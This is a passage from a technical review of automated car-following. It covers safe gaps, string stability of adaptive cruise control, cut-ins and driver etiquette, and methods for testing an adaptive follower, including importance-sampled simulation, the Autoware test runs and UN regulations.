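The strongest reason for lowering the floor would be evidence of the leader's physical braking limit. If the follower could establish that the vehicle ahead was a loaded lorry that could not brake harder than 6 m/s², the gap in the worked example could fall from 33.75 to 15 m without any prediction of the driver's behaviour. The follower would need a trustworthy record of the lorry's braking limit, such as a message from the lorry itself, and evidence that its own tyres had enough grip. It would also need to confirm that it had identified the right vehicle.

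*Safety Blind Spot in Remote Driving* notes that designers cannot assume that every driver will brake as hard as possible in an emergency, or even brake at all. Some people may never press the pedal hard enough to reach 8 m/s². If a follower could reliably identify those people from gentle everyday braking, it could safely drive closer to them, and more vehicles could use a crowded road.

The follower could not establish this by watching one driver. Weast estimates that human drivers cause about one injury crash per 50,000 hours of driving. To show that its leader brakes harder than the lower limit allows no more often than that, the follower would, by the 3/n rule, have to follow the same driver for 150,000 hours, or 17 years without a break, and see no such braking.

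A large fleet could gather better evidence by recording many drivers' emergency stops and how each driver had been driving beforehand. These records would show whether drivers with a gentle pattern also brake less hard in emergencies. If 3,000 emergency stops by gentle drivers included none above 6 m/s², the true share of their emergency stops above that level would probably be below one in 1,000. If these drivers made an emergency stop once every 100 hours, they would probably exceed 6 m/s² at most once in 100,000 hours.

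Collecting those stops would take about 300,000 hours of driving, which is realistic for a fleet. The stops would have to be recorded on the roads, in the weather and with the vehicles for which the follower would use the lower floor. The researchers would also have to define a gentle driver before looking at the emergency stops, because otherwise they could adjust the definition to exclude the drivers who braked hardest.

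The leader's car may also have automatic emergency braking (AEB), which can brake hard even if the driver normally brakes gently. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues write that some AEB systems brake at 1.5g. That is well above the design limit Koopman and colleagues give for most vehicles, but even at 1g (about 9.8 m/s²), a floor based on 6 m/s² would be too low. The fleet's evidence would therefore have to include stops made by the car as well as by the driver.

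## Copying the leader's speed changes or smoothing them

A follower's gap is a separate choice from how closely it copies the leader's acceleration. A follower 60 m back can copy every acceleration and braking, while one 45 m back can ignore small changes and hold a steady speed. However, when a follower doesn't copy a speed change, the gap grows or shrinks, so it needs extra distance to allow for this.

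### One speed change and four responses

Suppose the leader's speed rises and falls smoothly between 28 and 32 m/s, once every 30 s. The follower's speed does the same, but with a swing $g$ times as large and a lag of $r$ seconds:

$$v_L = V + A\sin\omega t, \qquad v_F = V + gA\sin\omega(t-r)$$

Here $V$ = 30 m/s, $A$ = 2 m/s and $\omega = 2\pi/30 \approx 0.21$ rad/s. If $g$ is 1, the follower copies the leader. A smaller value reduces the speed change and a larger one amplifies it. The gap then swings either side of its average by

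$$\frac{A}{\omega}\sqrt{1 + g^2 - 2g\cos\omega r}$$

The table uses a lag of 1 s. Its last column gives the smallest average gap at which the follower always keeps at least the minimum safe gap during the cycle, assuming as before that the leader could brake at 8 m/s². At a steady 30 m/s, the minimum safe gap is 33.75 m.

| Response | $g$ | Follower's speed | Peak acceleration | Gap swing | Average gap needed |
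|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold a steady speed | 0 | 30 m/s | 0 | ±9.5 m | 46 m |
| Halve the change | 0.5 | 29 to 31 m/s | 0.21 m/s² | ±5.0 m | 39 m |
| Copy | 1 | 28 to 32 m/s | 0.42 m/s² | ±2.0 m | 36 m |
| Amplify | 1.5 | 27 to 33 m/s | 0.63 m/s² | ±5.4 m | 44 m |

Halving the leader's speed change requires a gap only 3 m longer than copying it, while removing the change requires a gap 10 m longer. Amplifying the change has no advantage, since it requires a longer gap than copying and gives a rougher ride.

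The gap a follower needs to hold a steady speed also grows with the length of the leader's speed cycle. If the leader's speed varied by the same 2 m/s over 10 s, the gap would swing by only 3.2 m either way, but over two minutes it would swing by 38 m. A follower can therefore smooth out brief changes with little extra gap but has to copy slow ones. If the leader slows down permanently, every follower must eventually slow down too.

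### String stability

A line of vehicles is string stable if a disturbance shrinks as it passes from each vehicle to the next. In a string-unstable line, the disturbance grows, so light braking at the front can cause a traffic jam further back.

For the ordinary ACC law in the first section, the ratio $g$ depends on how fast the leader's speed varies:

$$g^2 = \frac{k_1^2 + k_2^2\omega^2}{(k_1-\omega^2)^2 + (k_1\tau + k_2)^2\omega^2}$$

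This is never above 1, at any frequency, if

$$k_1\tau^2 + 2k_2\tau \ge 2$$

With the values fitted to a real ACC car in that section ($k_1 = 0.053$ s⁻², $k_2 = 0.293$ s⁻¹ and $\tau = 0.937$ s), the left side is only 0.60, so a line of these cars is string unstable. Each car enlarges the 30-second speed change by 12%, and after ten cars a swing of 2 m/s grows to 6.3 m/s.

The same cars reduce any speed change with a cycle shorter than about 23 s, and halve one with a 10 s cycle. A string-unstable system can therefore calm some disturbances while amplifying others. With the same gains, a time gap of 2.7 s would make the line of cars string-stable, but the gap at 30 m/s would be 93 m. Higher gains would also help, but sensing delay, which the formula leaves out, makes stability harder to achieve.

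### Commercial ACC in road tests

Gunter and colleagues tested seven 2018 car models, and all were string unstable. They also drove seven identical ACC cars in a line, and each braked harder than the one in front. The braking became so strong that the last driver had to take over.

In *Model based string stability of adaptive cruise control systems using field data*, Gunter, Janssen and colleagues (2019) fitted a model to data from a 2015 luxury electric car and found the car string unstable at both its shortest and longest gap settings. In simulation, moderate-length lines of these cars still reduced some disturbances, as the formula predicts.

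*Car-following behavior characteristics of adaptive cruise control vehicles based on empirical experiments* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2021) gives the clearest account of when ACC amplifies the leader's speed changes, based on a three-vehicle test. A human driver led two identical electric cars with ACC switched on. The driver slowed by 2.2 or 4.5 m/s from a speed between 15.6 and 29.1 m/s, then either sped up again at once or held the lower speed for 10 to 15 s.

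When the leader sped up again immediately after slowing, the first ACC car reduced the slowdown in 46% of cases and amplified it in the rest. On average, it slowed by 0.43 m/s more than the leader at low speed on the shortest gap setting, and by 0.39 m/s less at motorway speed on a medium setting. Harder braking by the leader increased the amplification. When the leader held the lower speed, the ACC car almost never reduced the slowdown, because it had time to lose most of its spare gap and had to match the leader's speed.

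Delay explains much of the amplification. On the shortest setting, the car took an average of 1.33 s to respond, but its time gap was only 0.49 s (plus a fixed distance of about 17 m). If it copied a slowdown of 4.5 m/s with that delay, the gap would shrink by 6 m. Its desired gap would shrink by only 2.2 m, so it would be 3.8 m too close. To recover that distance, it has to drive more slowly than the leader for a while, which gives the next car a larger slowdown to follow.

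The second ACC car generally repeated the first car's behavior. When the first slowed more than its leader, the second usually slowed even more and tended to brake harder. Li and colleagues used these measurements to project a line of seven ACC cars. In this projection, the lowest speed fell from 18.5 m/s for the human leader to 11.5 m/s for the last car, and average braking rose from 0.70 to 1.45 m/s². Two cars are limited evidence for how seven would behave, but the result resembled the real seven-car run, which used a different manufacturer's cars.

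### Human drivers leave uneven gaps

Human drivers may calm traffic partly because they do not all keep the same time gap. Zhou, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Human adaptive variability stabilises collective traffic dynamics*, compared human and ACC driving using four sources:

- a line of 25 human-driven cars on a straight highway in Hefei, China
- 109 runs by 11 drivers who followed a car through set speed changes on a test track
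- the NGSIM recordings of Californian motorways
- recordings of 22 production cars with ACC in Europe

At each speed, the researchers found the range containing the middle 90% of gaps. For ACC cars, both ends of the range rose with speed in nearly straight lines, which is what a constant time gap produces. For human drivers, the lower end was also nearly straight, but above a speed that varied between about 14 and 34 km/h, the upper end rose much faster than it would have under the ACC pattern.

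Most time gaps on the test track were close to a typical value, but a minority were much longer. These long gaps grew longer still as speed rose above about 24 km/h. Zhou and colleagues suggest that they absorb small slowdowns before the slowdowns reach the next car.

In the Hefei run they highlight, no traffic wave formed along the 25 cars. When they simulated 24 identical ACC cars behind a leader with the same recorded speeds, six waves of slow traffic developed. Across four scenarios, the simulated ACC cars used 2.7 to 5.0 times as much fuel as the human-driven ones.

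This result agrees in direction with the road tests, but the size of the effect is doubtful. The simulation used one ACC model with the same settings in every car. It limited commanded acceleration to ±3 m/s², yet the root-mean-square acceleration was between 6.2 and 8.5 m/s² in three scenarios. The paper attributes the excess to hard braking in stop-and-go traffic, but to produce such figures, real cars would have to brake or accelerate close to the limits of their tyres for much of the drive.

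The human drivers did not always calm the traffic either, as the recordings chosen for the four scenarios ranged from smooth driving to strongly growing oscillations. The study compared recorded human drivers with simulated machines, which differ in many ways besides their gaps, so it does not show that uneven gaps caused the difference. The detailed time-gap measurements covered 9 to 34 km/h, so they are more relevant to queues than to a motorway at 108 km/h.

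A follower can use this idea and still behave consistently. It could let its gap vary within a band and correct it only near the edges, while always staying above the minimum safe gap.

### Smoother driving takes up more road

People can learn to smooth traffic, but the gaps they leave are a drawback. In *Learning to Car-Follow Using an Inertia-Oriented Driving Technique*, Mattas, Lucas-Alba and colleagues (2025) asked 12 drivers to follow a line of cars whose leader varied its speed between 30 and 45 km/h. The drivers then took an hour-long course on keeping a steady speed and repeated the drive.

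| Average per driver | Before the course | After the course |
|---|---|---|
| Mean speed | 7.7 m/s | 7.8 m/s |
| Standard deviation of speed | 2.5 m/s | 2.2 m/s |
| Distance to the car ahead | 21.2 m | 26.9 m |
| Distance's standard deviation | 8.1 m | 10.5 m |

Estimated fuel use fell by about 20%, with no loss of speed. However, each driver took up 5.7 m more road, so a queue of 100 such cars would be 570 m longer and could block a junction. The experiment had no control group, so practice on the circuit may explain some of the improvement. Only nine drivers had usable road data.

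A motorway lane of 5 m long cars travelling at 30 m/s carries about 2,160 vehicles an hour with 45 m gaps and 1,660 with 60 m gaps. A single follower that keeps a 60 m gap makes almost no difference to the lane's flow, and it may help the cars behind by preventing a traffic wave.

A controller can take those cars into account directly. Liu, Halder and colleagues (2025), in *Learn2Drive*, trained a neural network to maximise

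$$U = U_{\text{self}}\cos\phi + U_{\text{collective}}\sin\phi$$

where the first term represents the automated car's own energy efficiency and the second represents the stability of the human driver behind. At $\phi = 0$ the car considers only itself, and at $\phi = 90°$ only the driver behind. Moving from the selfish setting towards the collective one raised the average speed of the vehicles behind by at least 38% and damped oscillations. The tests were all simulations, so they don't show how real drivers would respond.

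### Cut-ins

Long gaps also give drivers in the next lane room to move in. Li and colleagues left out their car's longest gap setting because other drivers cut in so often that it was hard to complete a test. They also describe a Dutch trial in which seven ACC cars could not stay together on public roads because other drivers kept cutting in between them. Neither test measured how the number of cut-ins changed with the gap.

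If a 5 m car enters the middle of a 60 m gap, it leaves 27.5 m in front of the follower, which is less than the minimum safe gap at 30 m/s. The follower would need over half a minute to restore the 60 m gap by driving 1 m/s slower than the new leader. During that time another car could move in, and the drivers behind would also have to slow down. Copying a gentle leader at a moderate gap makes such cut-ins less likely.

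Alhuraish, Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles*, used recordings made by Waymo's automated cars in US cities. They found 706 cases in which a human driver cut in front of the Waymo car and 3,172 in which a human driver cut in front of another human-driven vehicle nearby. They measured the distance between the rear bumper of the car cutting in and the front bumper of the car behind it when the car cutting in crossed into the lane.

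Drivers cut in at a median distance of 7.58 m in front of Waymo cars and 9.57 m in front of human drivers. They were travelling faster when they cut in front of a Waymo car, but the difference in distance remained at similar speeds (7.51 m and 9.25 m). Distances below 5 m were less common in front of Waymo cars (9.1%) than in front of human drivers (14.4%).

This distance covers only the space behind the car cutting in, not the whole gap it entered, so the study doesn't show whether longer gaps attract more cut-ins. The raw counts can't show this either, because each recording had one Waymo car but could include many human-driven ones.

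Alhuraish and colleagues suggest that drivers may exploit automated cars because they expect the cars to give way, or may trust them to brake smoothly. The larger gaps that Waymo cars keep could also contribute. The exact distances are uncertain because two of the figures conflict. The median of the smallest distance during the whole lane change was 12.1 m for the Waymo cars, but it should not be larger than the 7.58 m measured at one moment of the same lane changes.

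In the two seconds after a cut-in, the median Waymo car slowed by 2.4 km/h and the median human-driven car by 1.4 km/h. A follower that predicts cut-ins can keep these speed drops small by easing off the accelerator early and rebuilding its gap gradually, unless it must brake to keep the minimum safe gap.

### Driving as other people expect

A follower whose speed and gap are similar to those of nearby drivers is also easier to predict. Huang, Zhang and Peng (2018), in *Developing Robot Driver Etiquette Based on Naturalistic Human Driving Behavior*, argue that automated cars should fit in with local driving habits. They noticed that other drivers often hit test vehicles, and suggested that the vehicles' unusual behaviour might be part of the cause.

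The description of normal driving comes from 161,009 stretches of car-following recorded in 98 cars in a project based around Ann Arbor, Michigan. Its values for acceleration and braking are the levels that each driver exceeded in only 2.5% of readings with the relevant pedal pressed, averaged over all drivers.

| | Highways | Local roads |
|---|---|---|
| Mean time gap | 1.42 s | 2.07 s |
| Middle half of drivers | 1.21 to 1.60 s | 1.77 to 2.33 s |
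| Upper end of usual acceleration | 0.72 m/s² | 1.19 m/s² |
| Upper end of usual braking | 2.81 m/s² | 2.64 m/s² |

At 30 m/s, the mean highway time gap corresponds to 43 m, close to the 45 m that suits the steady driver in the first section. A follower can match this and still keep its minimum safe gap, but it should not follow as closely as people sometimes do. The shortest 2.5% of a typical driver's highway time gaps were below about 0.44 s, or 13 m at 30 m/s.

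The data describe how people drive in one area and don't show whether an automated car that copies those drivers has fewer crashes. They are most useful for setting limits on everyday acceleration. A follower that usually speeds up at no more than about 0.7 m/s² on a motorway will not surprise the driver behind, even if its leader accelerates much harder.

### Passing harsh braking to the cars behind

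A follower that copies its leader exactly also copies the leader's bad habits. Suppose the frequent braker slows from 30 to 24 m/s at 3 m/s² and the follower does the same one second later. The gap shrinks by only 6 m, but the driver behind the follower also has to respond to braking at 3 m/s².

If the follower instead slows at 1 m/s² after the same delay, it takes six seconds to reach 24 m/s. The gap shrinks by 18 m, from 60 m to 42 m, and stays above the minimum safe gap throughout. The driver behind has three times as long to slow down. A follower that starts from 45 m doesn't have enough spare gap to respond this gently.

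The extra 15 m therefore benefits the cars behind as well as the occupant. In an emergency, the follower must still brake as hard as the situation requires, but braking early can help the driver behind because the brake lights come on sooner.

### How leaders react to a close follower

A close follower may change the driving it is trying to learn. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Rear Vehicle Matters*, looked for this effect in highD, a set of motorway recordings from Germany. They compared drivers with another vehicle less than 2 s behind them to drivers whose followers stayed further back, matching 477 pairs with similar speed changes.

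The closely followed drivers stayed an average of 2.38 s behind the vehicle ahead, compared with 2.62 s for the others. Speed varied by about the same amount in both groups, as expected from the matching. Liu and colleagues attribute the shorter gap to pressure from behind. Dense traffic could also explain some of the difference, because it brings vehicles closer together in front and behind, and roads with similar speeds can have different amounts of traffic.

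In the study, tailgating means following less than 2 s behind the leader. That would include a follower 45 m back at 30 m/s, and the average highway driver in Michigan. The effect may therefore apply to ordinary following, though a difference of a quarter of a second is small.

Leading drivers react more obviously when they are followed much more closely. *Modeling drivers' reaction when being tailgated* (Xu, Bao and Pradhan, 2021) examined 1,255 highway events with less than one second between the vehicles. More than half of the leading drivers changed lanes, while others slowed down, sped up or did not react. When the tailgating lasted two minutes or longer, the leading driver changed lanes in 95% of events. At 30 m/s, one second is 30 m, so a follower that respects the minimum safe gap of 33.75 m would not normally get this close.

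Both studies concern ordinary road traffic, and neither examined automated followers separately. A lead driver might react differently to a car they recognise as automated, or to one that holds an unusually constant distance. Alhuraish and colleagues review studies of automated cars, but these mainly concern people who drive behind the automated car or cut in front of it.

A leader who feels pressured by a car close behind may drive closer to the next vehicle and have to brake more often. The automated follower would then record frequent braking as the driver's habit, even though its own closeness helped cause it. To check, it can drop back for a few minutes and compare how often the leader brakes before and after in similar traffic. If the leader brakes less often, the longer gap is probably worth keeping.

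### A rule for gentle, erratic and aggressive leaders

The follower should first keep the minimum safe gap, then decide how much of the leader's motion to copy. The table gives a possible rule for a motorway at 30 m/s. Its numbers come from the examples above and would need testing.

| Leader | Target gap | When the leader speeds up | When the leader slows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gentle: changes speed slowly and rarely brakes | 45 m | Copy, up to about 0.7 m/s² | Copy, starting as early as possible |
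| Erratic: often slows and speeds up again within half a minute | 60 m | Wait to see whether the higher speed lasts | Lift off and let the spare gap absorb the change |
| Aggressive: accelerates hard, follows closely and brakes late | 60 m or more | Accelerate normally and let the leader pull away | Start early and brake more gently than the leader |

For an erratic leader, the follower can calculate how much to copy from the size and length of the usual speed changes. If it can let the gap swing by $m$ metres either way, and its lag is short, it should copy a share of about

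$$g = 1 - \frac{m\omega}{A}$$

or nothing if the result is negative. Behind the leader that varies between 28 and 32 m/s every 30 s, a swing of 5 m allows the follower to copy about half of each change. If the leader stays at a new speed for longer than its usual cycle, the follower should move to that speed too.

If an aggressive leader is also erratic, the follower should use the longer gap and the lower acceleration limit. It shouldn't try to close the gap when the leader speeds away, because a driver who tailgates will probably have to brake again soon.

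If other drivers repeatedly cut in, the follower can reduce its gap and copy more of the leader's motion. It should stop reducing the gap at the safe minimum, even if the cut-ins continue.

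## Testing an adaptive follower

A rule for following gentle, erratic and aggressive leaders is useful only if it works behind drivers the system has not followed before. The follower must also stay safe when a leader who has driven calmly for twenty minutes makes an emergency stop. Testing can start with recorded data and end on public roads, so that the cheaper early tests catch most faults before anyone is at risk.

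### From recorded data to public roads

The first test can be done without a car. The software is given a recording of ten minutes of a leader's driving and predicts what that driver will do in the next ten. The designers must keep all data from the test drivers out of the training data. Otherwise a reading at 12.1 s may be in the test while its near-copy at 12.0 s is in the training data, and almost any method will look accurate. The prediction should also be more accurate than one made for the average driver. If it is, the first ten minutes of driving reveal something about the next ten. This test doesn't show whether the follower uses the prediction well.

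Replay also tests the control. A simulated follower drives behind a recorded leader, so the leader's braking is real and the designers can run two versions of the software behind the same driver. However, the recorded leader never reacts to the follower. If the follower closes to 10 m, a real driver might change lanes, but the recorded leader continues as before. Cut-ins can also be unrealistic. A recorded car moves into the lane when it did in the original traffic, even if the simulated follower now occupies that space, and no car moves into a long gap that exists only in the simulation.

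A randomly generated leader can do things that no recording contains, such as braking at 8 m/s² after twenty minutes of gentle driving. Designers can run it millions of times, and it can react to the follower if its model includes the car behind. If the model misrepresents how people drive, the test results will be unrealistic too.

Next, a person can drive the leader in a driving simulator while the automated follower appears in the mirrors. The test then includes a real driver's habits and reactions to the follower, and a virtual deer can safely trigger an emergency stop. But people may brake differently when they cannot feel the deceleration and cannot get hurt. *Automated-Truck Penetration Shapes Human Drivers' Car-Following Margins Near Motorway Ramps* (2026), a simulator study, cites research on how well car-following models transfer between simulators and real traffic.

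A test track adds real tyres, brakes and radar, but the risk of a crash limits how hard the leader can brake. In the track tests for *Cooperative Adaptive Cruise Control with Constant Distance Gaps for Retrofitted Legacy Vehicles*, the researchers avoided braking at the physical limit and used 4 m/s² to represent an emergency. They reasoned that the design was robust if its versions differed in the same ways when braking as when pulling away. The versions behaved consistently and stopped within about 0.25 m of the intended gap. A stop at 8 m/s² could still reach tyre and brake limits that these tests did not approach.

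In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) used two methods to reduce this danger at Mcity, the University of Michigan's test track. One is a robotic platform that carries a dummy car and is low enough for a real car to drive over. The other is augmented reality, in which a real car on an empty track responds to simulated traffic.

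The test also needs a lot of space. A car travelling at 30 m/s covers 36 km in twenty minutes, and would drive the length of Mcity's 1,000-foot (305 m) main road in about ten seconds. The tester must either use a long oval track or load a simulated history into the follower before the run.

Public roads offer the widest range of drivers to test against. In *On-Road Testing to Characterize Speed-Following Behavior in Production Automated Vehicles* (2024), researchers collected thousands of hours of automated driving in a Tesla Model 3. They combined this with runs behind a lead car that made preset changes in speed, which let them tune the speed, gap and delay terms of an ACC formula separately.

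Measuring crash rates by driving on roads is very slow. US drivers average about 530,000 miles per police-reported crash and nearly 100 million per fatal crash, according to *Accelerated Evaluation of Automated Vehicles in Car-Following Maneuvers* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2016). By the 3/n rule from the discussion of safe gaps, a follower would have to drive about 300 million miles without a fatal crash to show that its fatal crash rate is no worse than that of human drivers.

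Every software change also undermines the evidence collected so far, as Karunakaran, Worrall and Nebot (2020) point out in *Efficient statistical validation with edge cases to evaluate Highly Automated Vehicles*. An adaptive follower changes its own settings whenever it meets a new leader, so the evidence has to cover the learning procedure and every setting it can produce.

### Sampling dangerous leaders more often

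Simulation with realistic leaders has the same problem as road driving: almost all runs are uneventful. Accelerated evaluation makes dangerous behaviour more common, then weights each run to correct for this.

Suppose a leader makes an emergency stop in one run out of 10,000, and the follower hits it in 4% of those stops. The true crash rate is 4 per million runs, so ordinary simulation would need about five million runs to produce 20 crashes. Now let the leader make an emergency stop in half of the runs. A thousand runs contain about 500 stops and 20 crashes. Emergency stops are 5,000 times as common as they should be, so each crash gets a weight of 1/5,000. The estimate is

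$$\frac{20 \times 0.0002}{1000} = 4 \text{ per million}$$

which is the right answer from a five-thousandth of the runs. The general formula for $n$ runs is

$$\hat\gamma = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} I_i\,\frac{f(x_i)}{f^*(x_i)}$$

where $I_i$ is 1 if run $i$ ends in a crash and 0 otherwise. The fraction is the probability of the leader's behaviour $x_i$ in normal driving divided by its probability in the test. Statisticians call this importance sampling.

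Zhao and colleagues applied it to car-following in 2016, which they believed nobody had done before. Their data came from 98 cars in Ann Arbor, Michigan, which recorded 163,332 stretches of car-following. They kept stretches longer than 50 s with no cut-ins or lane changes. From these they fitted a random model of the leader:

$$a_{k+1} = h_0 + h_1 a_k + h_2 v_k + u_k$$

In each 0.3 s step, the leader's new acceleration is about 85% of the previous one, plus a random change $u_k$ with a standard deviation of 0.39 m/s² and a small term that pulls the speed towards 24 m/s. The simulated follower started 40 m behind the leader at 20 m/s, with a target time gap of 2 s.

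The researchers made crashes more likely by adding a bias to the leader's acceleration at every step. They calculated the most probable series of random changes that would cause a crash at a given moment, and picked that moment at random for each run. They ran both the normal and accelerated simulations until each estimate was within 20% at 80% confidence.

| Event | Normal runs needed | Accelerated runs needed | Speed-up |
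|---|---|---|---|
| Gap below 30 feet (9.1 m) | 1.07 million | 3,260 | 328 times |
| Crash | 430 million | 3,840 | 112,000 times |
| Moderate or worse injury | 420 million | 3,100 | 135,000 times |

Simply widening the spread of the leader's random accelerations did not give a stable estimate of the crash rate, even after a million runs, because the accelerations mostly cancelled each other out.

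The crashes shared a pattern in which the leader sped up, the follower accelerated to close the gap, and the leader then braked hard when the follower was going too fast. Zhao and colleagues noted that the European consumer tests and ISO standard tests of the time did not include this manoeuvre. It matters particularly for an adaptive follower, which may close gaps most readily after a long calm period.

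Both methods gave the same crash rate, which shows that the weighting works. But both used the same leader, so their agreement does not show that the crash rate is realistic. With the fitted values, the leader's acceleration has a standard deviation of only about 0.75 m/s². Braking at 8 m/s² is more than ten standard deviations from the average, so it would occur in fewer than one reading in 10²⁵. Real drivers make emergency stops far more often. The researchers had also smoothed the recorded accelerations over 1.6 s, which makes short, sharp braking look gentler.

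Every simulated leader also has the same habits, so a follower has no individual pattern to learn. A better simulation would first pick a type of driver at random for each leader and then generate that driver's behaviour.

Long histories make the weights harder to use. A 20-minute history has 4,000 steps of 0.3 s. If the tester biased every step by a tenth of its standard deviation, the weights would typically vary by a factor of more than 500 either way, and a few runs would dominate the estimate. It is better to change only the braking that follows the calm period.

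### What came after the 2016 study

Later work extended the method from one leader to whole traffic scenes. Feng, Yan and colleagues (2021), in *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment*, trained the surrounding vehicles to make a hostile manoeuvre only at selected moments and otherwise drive normally. These occasional manoeuvres greatly reduced the number of test miles needed without biasing the result, and they suit an adaptive follower for the reason just given.

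*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (2026), by a team that includes Feng, combines this approach with separate basic driving tests. The test is black-box, so an outside organisation can run it without access to the vehicle's software.

Other methods search for failures without estimating how common they are. Karunakaran and colleagues trained a simulated pedestrian to provoke a car into breaking the RSS safe-distance rule, then divided the number of successful runs by the total. That fraction is not a real-world success rate, because the training pushes the pedestrian towards causing failures and the calculation does not weight the runs to correct for this.

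Such searches are still useful for finding faults. *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) applied two of them to a commercial automated lorry. In the test, a car cut in front of the lorry while sensor noise distorted the car's apparent position. The searches found rare failures that ordinary random simulation had missed. Tests of an adaptive follower need the same combination of awkward driving and bad measurements, since either can corrupt what the follower learns.

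A search that finds no failures does not prove that none exist. In *Towards Guaranteed Safety Assurance of Automated Driving Systems with Scenario Sampling*, Weng, Capito and colleagues (2021) studied how many sampled runs are enough, using a car following a lead vehicle as their example. They distinguish checking a claim, such as "the follower is safe from any starting gap above 30 m", from finding the smallest gap for which such a claim is true. Finding the smallest gap is harder, and some plausible search methods can fail to do it even with unlimited samples.

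### 120 runs with Autoware

The most detailed recent results for ordinary following come from Part II of the Michigan assessment, published in October 2026. Liu and colleagues tested Autoware.Universe, an open-source automated driving system, in a simulation of Mcity. They gave it the exact positions of other vehicles, so the test did not cover its sensors.

In each run, the leader accelerated from rest, held a steady speed until the gap settled, and then braked to a stop at 0.3 to 7.0 m/s². The team ran each of 40 combinations of acceleration, speed and braking three times. On an empty road, Autoware drove at 8.3 m/s (30 km/h).

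| Measure | Range over 120 runs | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Delay in starting after the leader | 1.9 to 2.9 s | 2.0 s |
| Smallest time gap at steady speed | 5.54 to 9.40 s | 8.51 s |
| Gap when Autoware began to brake | 17.3 to 59.6 m | 41.1 m |
| Gap after both had stopped | 7.42 to 7.75 m | 7.52 m |

There were no collisions. The final gap varied by only 33 cm and was almost uncorrelated with how hard the leader braked (−0.12).

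The long following distance explains most of this. At 8.3 m/s, a time gap of 8.51 s is 71 m, while the formula and braking values from the earlier worked example give a minimum safe gap of 5.6 m. Even the smallest gap at which Autoware started to brake was three times the 5.7 m needed to stop from that speed at 6 m/s². Autoware could have avoided hitting a leader that stopped instantly, so how hard the leader braked made little difference.

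Those distances would be impractical in traffic. One lane of 5 m cars spaced this way would carry about 400 vehicles an hour. At the same speed, it would carry about 1,350 with a time gap of 2.07 s, the average Huang and colleagues measured on local roads in Michigan. An adaptive follower should therefore complete the same 120 runs without a collision at a time gap closer to 2 s.

The runs make a useful baseline because they cover a wide range of braking and anyone can repeat them with other software. They do not test learning, because each leader brakes only once, at the end, and the follower has no earlier braking to learn from. Zero collisions in 120 runs would also be consistent with a true collision rate of up to 2.5%, or more if the three repeats of each combination were nearly identical.

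Success at following did not carry over to other situations. Autoware passed 6 of the 14 basic driving tests. When results from about 3,500 simulated laps among hostile traffic were weighted to represent normal driving, its estimated crash rate was 3 per thousand miles, about 1,000 times the human rate.

### Official tests and systems that learn

Consumer and regulatory tests have traditionally used a lead vehicle with a preset motion. Zhao and colleagues describe leaders that are stationary, drive at a constant speed or brake at a constant rate, and cite the protocol of the consumer organisation Euro NCAP as an example. They warn that a carmaker that knows the tests in advance can tune an automated car to excel in them. Liu and colleagues object that Euro NCAP and its US and Chinese counterparts still test whether a particular feature works in a predefined situation, not how a vehicle drives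 overall.

A preset braking test is easy to repeat, but it gives an adaptive follower too little time to learn how the test vehicle ahead drives. The follower would still be using its starting values when the braking began, so the result would be much the same with learning switched on or off. A car could therefore pass the test but follow too closely after twenty minutes behind a calm driver.

The newest international rules rely less on tests of this kind. In June 2026, a UN forum approved the first global regulations for fully automated driving, as UN News (2026) reported in *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*. They include UN Regulation No. 185, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a website that tracks vehicle rules. In the site's record of the negotiations, *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a co-chair of the drafting group explained that the drafts rely more on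 the manufacturer's safety management, its safety case and monitoring in service than on strict pass or fail tests. A safety case is a documented argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough.

A parallel global regulation requires simulation, track tests and road tests, followed by monitoring once the vehicles are in service, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). Both regulations cover fully automated vehicles. For systems that assist a human driver, *UN Regulation No 171* (UNECE, 2024) has separate sections on validating the system, monitoring its operation and identifying its software.

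Draft UN guidance on artificial intelligence from 2023, as summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, recommends that software updates from AI should not significantly change a certified function without a new certification. It also recommends validating AI systems before deployment.

This may restrict an adaptive follower, depending on what the car changes as it learns. If the car only updates its estimate of the leader and keeps the same program and safety limits, the manufacturer could argue that the certified function has not changed. That argument is much weaker if the car rewrites its own control rules or lowers its minimum gap. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the group responsible for Regulation 185 expects to finish further amendments by January 2029, and these may clarify the rules.

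### A test for bad learning

A test of learning needs a calm period long enough for the follower to form an expectation, then an event that contradicts it. The table lists four versions of this test for a motorway at 30 m/s. Each run ends with the leader braking to a stop at 8 m/s².

| Test | Before the emergency stop | Fault it could expose |
|---|---|---|
| Calm leader | 20 minutes of gentle driving, with no braking above 1 m/s² | The follower treats the hardest braking so far as the limit |
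| New leader | The same 20 minutes, then a different car becomes the leader | The follower keeps its old estimates |
| Noisy sensors | The same 20 minutes, with larger errors and brief false readings | Noise hides real braking or creates false braking |
| Leader becomes erratic | The same 20 minutes, then ten minutes of slowing from 30 to 24 m/s at 3 m/s² every half minute | The follower adapts too slowly |

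**Calm leader.** The minimum safe gap from the earlier worked example is 33.75 m, so a follower that stays 45 m behind the calm driver stops with 11.25 m to spare. If learning has let the gap shrink to 30 m, the follower hits the leader at 6.7 m/s, and the occupant would have seen nothing wrong in the previous twenty minutes.

The final gap is more informative than a pass or fail. A follower that stops 1 m behind the leader and one that stops 11 m behind have both avoided a crash, but the first has almost no margin for a worn tyre. The test should also include the pattern Zhao and colleagues found, in which the leader speeds up, then brakes while the follower is catching up. For a follower travelling at 32 m/s behind a leader at 30 m/s, the minimum safe gap is 45 m.

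One set of runs should replace a calm leader with an erratic one. When the first leader exits, the follower usually has to catch up with the next car, and its old estimates do the most damage then. The new leader should brake 5 s, 30 s and 5 minutes after the change, in separate runs. The two cars should look alike, so that the follower has to detect the change from its tracking and not from the shape of the car. A second set of runs can reverse the order, to check that the follower does not keep a 60 m gap behind the calm driver for the next ten minutes.

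To test the follower with noisy sensors, the tester can raise the random error in speed from 0.1 to 0.3 m/s and make the radar track a slower lorry in the next lane for 0.4 s. Tracking the lorry makes the car ahead appear to brake, but this false braking event should not change the follower's behaviour for the rest of the drive.

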